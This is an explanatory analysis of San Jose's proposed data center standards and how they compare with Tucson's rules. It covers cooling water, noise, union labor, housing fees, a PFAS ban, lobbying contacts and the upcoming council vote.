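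Tucson's draft rules on drinking water look stricter. An April version of the City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026) describes rules that would prohibit using drinking water for cooling at sites that use less than about 7.5 million gallons a month. Larger users would need the mayor and council to approve a conservation plan. Rue Ferrari, which San Jose approved last year, is expected to use about 800,000 gallons of drinking water a month. If it counted as a data center in Tucson, it could not use any of that water for cooling.

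Sewer monitoring would be a useful addition to San Jose's existing permits because it could show whether salts or treatment chemicals are building up in the area's recycled water. The city would have to choose which chemicals to test for, and testing only after a complaint would miss gradual changes.

### Noise, light and distance from homes

Neighbors care about how loud a site is at their windows, and installing sound dampeners does not guarantee a particular noise level there. Without dampeners, equipment like Microsoft's could exceed the city's nighttime limit of 55 dBA out to about 670 feet. Cutting the noise by 10 dBA would reduce that distance to about 210 feet. Whether dampeners would be enough at Silver Creek Valley Road depends on where the nearest homes are and how much the dampeners quiet the fans.

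The critics' objection about constant low-frequency sound is also reasonable, because barriers and dampeners usually work less well on a deep hum and dBA readings understate it. Tucson's proposed noise rules mention infrasound. San Jose could require sound measurements at several frequencies before a site opens and again once it is busy, and repairs if the results are worse than forecast. That would settle complaints better than requiring a particular device.

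Outdoor lighting has received much less attention. Rules on appearance could require shielded lamps, which would matter most beside wildlife habitat in Alviso. KQED reports that critics consider the standards too weak to protect people and wildlife.

None of the summaries of San Jose's proposed standards includes a minimum distance between data centers and homes. A distance rule is easy to check and still protects residents when equipment wears out. But it would be hard to apply to the three downtown proposals that combine apartments with data centers. The city could exempt those projects, though their residents would need the protection most. A limit on noise inside the apartments might work better there, with a minimum distance for other sites.

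### Union labor

Mahan wants data center developers to use union labor. The idea came up early. Govly (2026), a service that tracks government business, lists project labor agreements among the topics at a committee meeting on May 27. In these agreements, developers and construction unions settle pay, hiring and working conditions before construction starts. Private developers do not normally have to sign one to get a building permit.

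Federal labor law may limit the labor terms the city can require. In 1993, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a Massachusetts agency to require a project labor agreement for the cleanup of Boston Harbor because the agency was acting much as a private owner would. A city that uses a permit to impose the same terms on someone else's project is acting as a regulator, which is harder to defend.

San Jose should therefore have a stronger case on the Prologis campus, where it owns the land, than at Silver Creek Valley Road, where it seems to be only a regulator. Mahan's promise of "no subsidies" makes the case harder to make, since a subsidy would give the city a financial stake in the project. Many large developers may sign agreements anyway to secure enough skilled workers.

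### Fees and community benefits

The housing fee might be a smaller change than it sounds. San Jose has charged affordable housing fees on many new commercial buildings since 2020, so only the amount above what a data center would already pay would be new. Santa Clara's affordable housing ordinance, which also applies to data centers, is projected to have raised $5.65 million from them since 2019, or less than $1 million a year.

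A one-time fee would raise $516,000 from the Silver Creek project for each dollar charged per square foot, so a $5 fee would raise about $2.6 million. An affordable apartment in San Jose can cost close to $1 million to build, so that would cover the full cost of two or three, or help finance a larger number.

Charging by the square foot would also favor buildings that use the most power per square foot. Google's 250 MW complex in Alviso has slightly less floor area than the Silver Creek project, so it would pay a little less while drawing two and a half times as much power. If the city instead charged $26,000 per megawatt, Silver Creek would still pay about $2.6 million, but Google would pay $6.5 million.

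Data centers' small workforces may limit the size of the fee. Cities usually justify housing fees on commercial buildings by the number of new workers who will need affordable housing. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that fees set by legislation are not exempt from the constitutional test for permit conditions, which requires that they be related to a project's effects and roughly proportional to those effects. A large housing fee on a building with few workers could therefore be hard to defend.

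Mahan's proposed fund to reduce residents' electricity bills may face a similar problem if developers have to pay into it. The city has more freedom when a developer agrees to pay as part of a larger deal, such as a sale or lease of public land.

### Notice and enforcement

The committee asked for a "clear and consistent process" for notifying residents about new data centers, building on the city's existing outreach policy. The city has since put its list of projects online, as Deputy City Manager Manuel Pineda promised in June. The list helps people who know to look for it, but someone half a mile from Silver Creek Valley Road may still not be notified. Under the policy, the city normally mails hearing notices only to addresses within 500 feet, or 1,000 feet for large projects. Mailing a letter to everyone within half a mile when a developer applies would cost very little compared with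 the project.

The standards would be harder to enforce once a data center is operating. Inspectors can check dampeners and cooling equipment before a building opens, but renewable power, water use and generator tests need checking for decades. The city could revoke the permit, but officials would probably hesitate to close a data center that other businesses depend on. Fines that rise with each violation would be a more believable threat.

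The strength of the standards also depends on how easily the city can make exceptions. KQED describes the rules as mandates, but the memo that led to them called for a flexible framework. Some flexibility is sensible, since a site without a recycled water pipe nearby needs another way to comply. To keep exceptions from becoming routine, the city could require a public hearing and an equally protective alternative for each one.

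### Who would approve projects

On November 18, the Planning Commission unanimously recommended the standards with one significant change. Chu reports that the commission wants commissioners to have the authority to approve new projects, which the planning director now has in most cases.

The change could let opponents of the Silver Creek project take their case to elected officials. When the planning director decides on a special use permit, an appeal normally ends at the Planning Commission. If the commission decided first and the city followed its procedure for conditional use permits, appeals would go to the City Council.

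The commission would presumably still have to approve projects that meet the rules, so the change would not let residents veto a data center they dislike. It could also add months to an application that reaches the council, but that delay seems reasonable for a building that may operate for decades.

### The proposed PFAS ban

Mahan and some of his colleagues have separately proposed banning PFAS in data centers. The effect would depend on how the ban defined PFAS. A narrow definition would leave out most common refrigerants, so the ban might do little. A broad one would cover many of the refrigerants in large chillers, some gases that put out fires in server rooms, and the insulation on many data cables. Some computer chips and circuit boards contain PFAS too. No developer could build a modern data center under a ban that used the broad definition and had no exceptions.

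A more practical ban would list the uses it covers. Liquids that boil directly on chips would be a good place to start, because operators can use other cooling methods. Refrigerants would be harder to restrict. Federal rules are already phasing out R-410A, the refrigerant planned for Microsoft's site, in new equipment. One common replacement, R-32, is not PFAS even under the broad definition, but another, R-454B, is about 31 percent PFAS under that definition. Ammonia contains no PFAS and works well in large chillers, but it is toxic, so leaks are a concern near homes.

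Before issuing a building permit for the Silver Creek project, the city could require a list of refrigerants, coolants and fire-suppression gases. It could then require yearly records of refills, which would show how much had leaked.

### Are they among the strictest anywhere?

In November, Mahan promised "the highest standards in the country in every area" that residents were worried about, according to Focal News. By December he was calling them "some of the highest, strictest" around, which is easier to defend.

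Any city that prohibits data centers has a stricter rule. Voters in Monterey Park approved a permanent ban in June. In September, three members of Hayward's council, including the mayor, asked their colleagues to start changing the zoning code to prohibit new data centers, according to the City of Hayward's *Hayward Council to consider move to ban data centers*. Mahan presumably means rules for cities that still want data centers, and Tucson is a better comparison for those. In *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers*, the City of Tucson describes large data centers as "among the most highly regulated land uses" in the city. Some details below come from Tucson's drafts and may have changed in the final version.

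| Subject | San Jose (proposed) | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Planning director now; the Planning Commission wants the role | Mayor and council |
| Distance from homes | None in the summaries | Minimum separation |
| Electricity | Renewable | Draft: disclose the share that is renewable |
| Cooling water | Recycled water or low-water cooling | Draft: no drinking water for cooling at smaller users; council approval of larger users' plans |
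| Backup power | Limits on tests | Draft: two hours of batteries, plus rules on high-emitting generators |
| Noise | Sound dampeners | Draft: screening and a noise plan, with infrasound included |

San Jose looks stricter on electricity, and its housing fee and union labor rule go beyond what zoning codes usually cover. Tucson looks stricter on distance, backup power and who decides. Residents have complained about generators and noise throughout the dispute, so Mahan's November promise seems too strong. His December claim is plausible, but it depends on where the limits are set, since weak limits on many subjects would not make San Jose strict.

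Tucson's proposed definition is also broader. The City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (May 28, 2026) proposes covering any facility, or part of one, that houses networked computers and either exceeds 25,000 square feet or uses more than 20 MW. Buildings on the same site and under the same control would be counted together. Google's Alviso complex would very likely count as a data center under that test, regardless of who used its servers.

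Mahan also said the city had to act because neither the state nor the federal government had set standards for the industry. That omits the seven laws California passed in September, but he is right about noise and distance from homes, which those laws leave to cities.

### What critics say is missing

Opponents think the largest gap is the lack of a study of how several data centers would affect one neighborhood. Focal News' *San José Council to Vote on Data Center Rules After Intense Lobbying* (2026) reports that they want a moratorium on data centers and large energy projects until the combined health effects have been studied. Deborah York of Alviso told The Santa Clara that if officials were serious, they would have said, "let's get a group of scientists in here." City officials point instead to the dozens of community meetings they held and to environmental reviews of individual projects.

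The council can learn what residents worry about from meetings, but it would need a study to estimate how much exhaust would reach Alviso if every generator there started at once. It could still adopt the standards before the study is finished, as long as it can tighten them later and apply the changes to projects not yet built. Waiting would leave the current, weaker rules in force unless the council also stopped approvals, so the case for delaying the standards is weaker than the case for delaying large projects in Alviso.

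Marcos Espinoza of Alviso in Action believes the city is writing the standards to make approval easier for data center companies. Uniform rules probably would do that, because a developer who knows the requirements can design for them from the start, and a planning official has less reason to refuse a project that meets them all. Residents would lose some of their chance to argue for tougher conditions case by case, which is a fair exchange only if the rules are strict.

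Councilmember Michael Mulcahy told residents in November, "I'm asking that you hold us to it." Residents would need measurable limits and public reports to do that.

### Lobbying at City Hall

Developers, technology companies and unions met officials privately while residents spoke at public meetings. KQED reviewed the city's lobbying records and found that lobbyists discussed data centers and large energy projects with officials more than any other subject in the second half of 2026. Focal News' *San José Council to Decide Data Center Rules After Record Lobbying Surge* (2026), which retells KQED's report, counts 264 of these contacts between June 28 and November 28, an average of 12 a week and nearly 38 percent of all lobbying contacts. Housing developments accounted for 193 contacts.

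| Official | Contacts with lobbyists |
|---|---|
| Manuel Pineda, deputy city manager | 32 |
| Vincent Rocha, senior adviser to Mahan | 24 |
| Matt Mahan, mayor | 14 |
| David Cohen, councilmember for Alviso | 14 |

Pineda runs the city's data center programs. Lobbyists for Prologis, which wants to build in both North and South San Jose, had more than a dozen meetings and calls with him. If all of those are in his total, they make up at least about 40 percent of it. Some of that contact would be normal for a company negotiating to develop city land, but it also means he was hearing regularly from a developer whose projects the standards would cover.

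Google's representatives met Mahan and councilmembers several times about the company's Alviso complex. Jean Cohen, who heads the South Bay Labor Council, a federation of unions, discussed data centers and local hiring with Mahan and nine of the ten other councilmembers. KQED reports that the industry's supporters wanted regulations or approvals tailored in their favor.

The number of contacts does not show how much influence the lobbyists had. A five-minute call may count the same as a long meeting, and lobbying increases when a city is writing rules for an industry. Allowing low-water cooling as an alternative to recycled water would suit many developers, but city engineers could have suggested the change for good reasons. Comparing successive drafts with lobbyists' written requests would test their influence better than counting contacts.

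Mahan defends the meetings as long as officials record them on their calendars. He says "people need to know who we're meeting with at all times," and that labor and environmental groups should both be able to bring lawyers and technical experts to explain detailed concerns to staff. This is a good argument for the meetings, because rules on generators and cooling are technical, and officials would probably write worse rules if they never spoke to the people who build these systems.

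Access is still unequal. Davina Hurt, director of government ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, contrasts a 30-minute private meeting with the three minutes a resident might get to speak in public. At San Jose council meetings, speakers have sometimes had only one minute. Hurt argues that "residents should be able to see who was in the room and why." Calendars show who attended, and the city could show why by publishing what each lobbyist asked for and whether staff agreed.

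### Campaign donors

In *Don’t let San Jose's mayor sell out the city*, an op-ed published the day before the vote, Brammer (2026) accuses Mahan of favoring his corporate donors. The lobbying figures do not establish that, because they count conversations rather than contributions. To support the accusation, someone would have to use campaign finance filings to identify donors with data center projects, then show that those companies got something they would not otherwise have received.

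The city already tells applicants for individual permits to disclose contributions of more than $500 made in the previous 12 months (San José City Council, *Amended Agenda*, 2025). The state law behind this notice, the Levine Act, can also require an official who took more than that from an applicant to stay out of the decision. The act normally does not cover general development standards, which affect many companies. A company could therefore donate to a councilmember without triggering the act, even if that member later votes on the standards.

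If the Planning Commission's recommendation led to more permit appeals before the council, the disclosure rule would apply to more of the council's decisions on data centers.

### The December 8 vote

The council is due to vote on the standards on December 8, and KQED expects it to approve them. It also has to decide whether to give the Planning Commission authority over new projects and whether to adopt Councilmember Pamela Campos's 45-day moratorium. Any part of the package adopted as an ordinary ordinance would normally need a second vote at a later meeting and then 30 days to take effect. In that case, the new rules would not apply to the Silver Creek project and the others under review until mid-January at the earliest.
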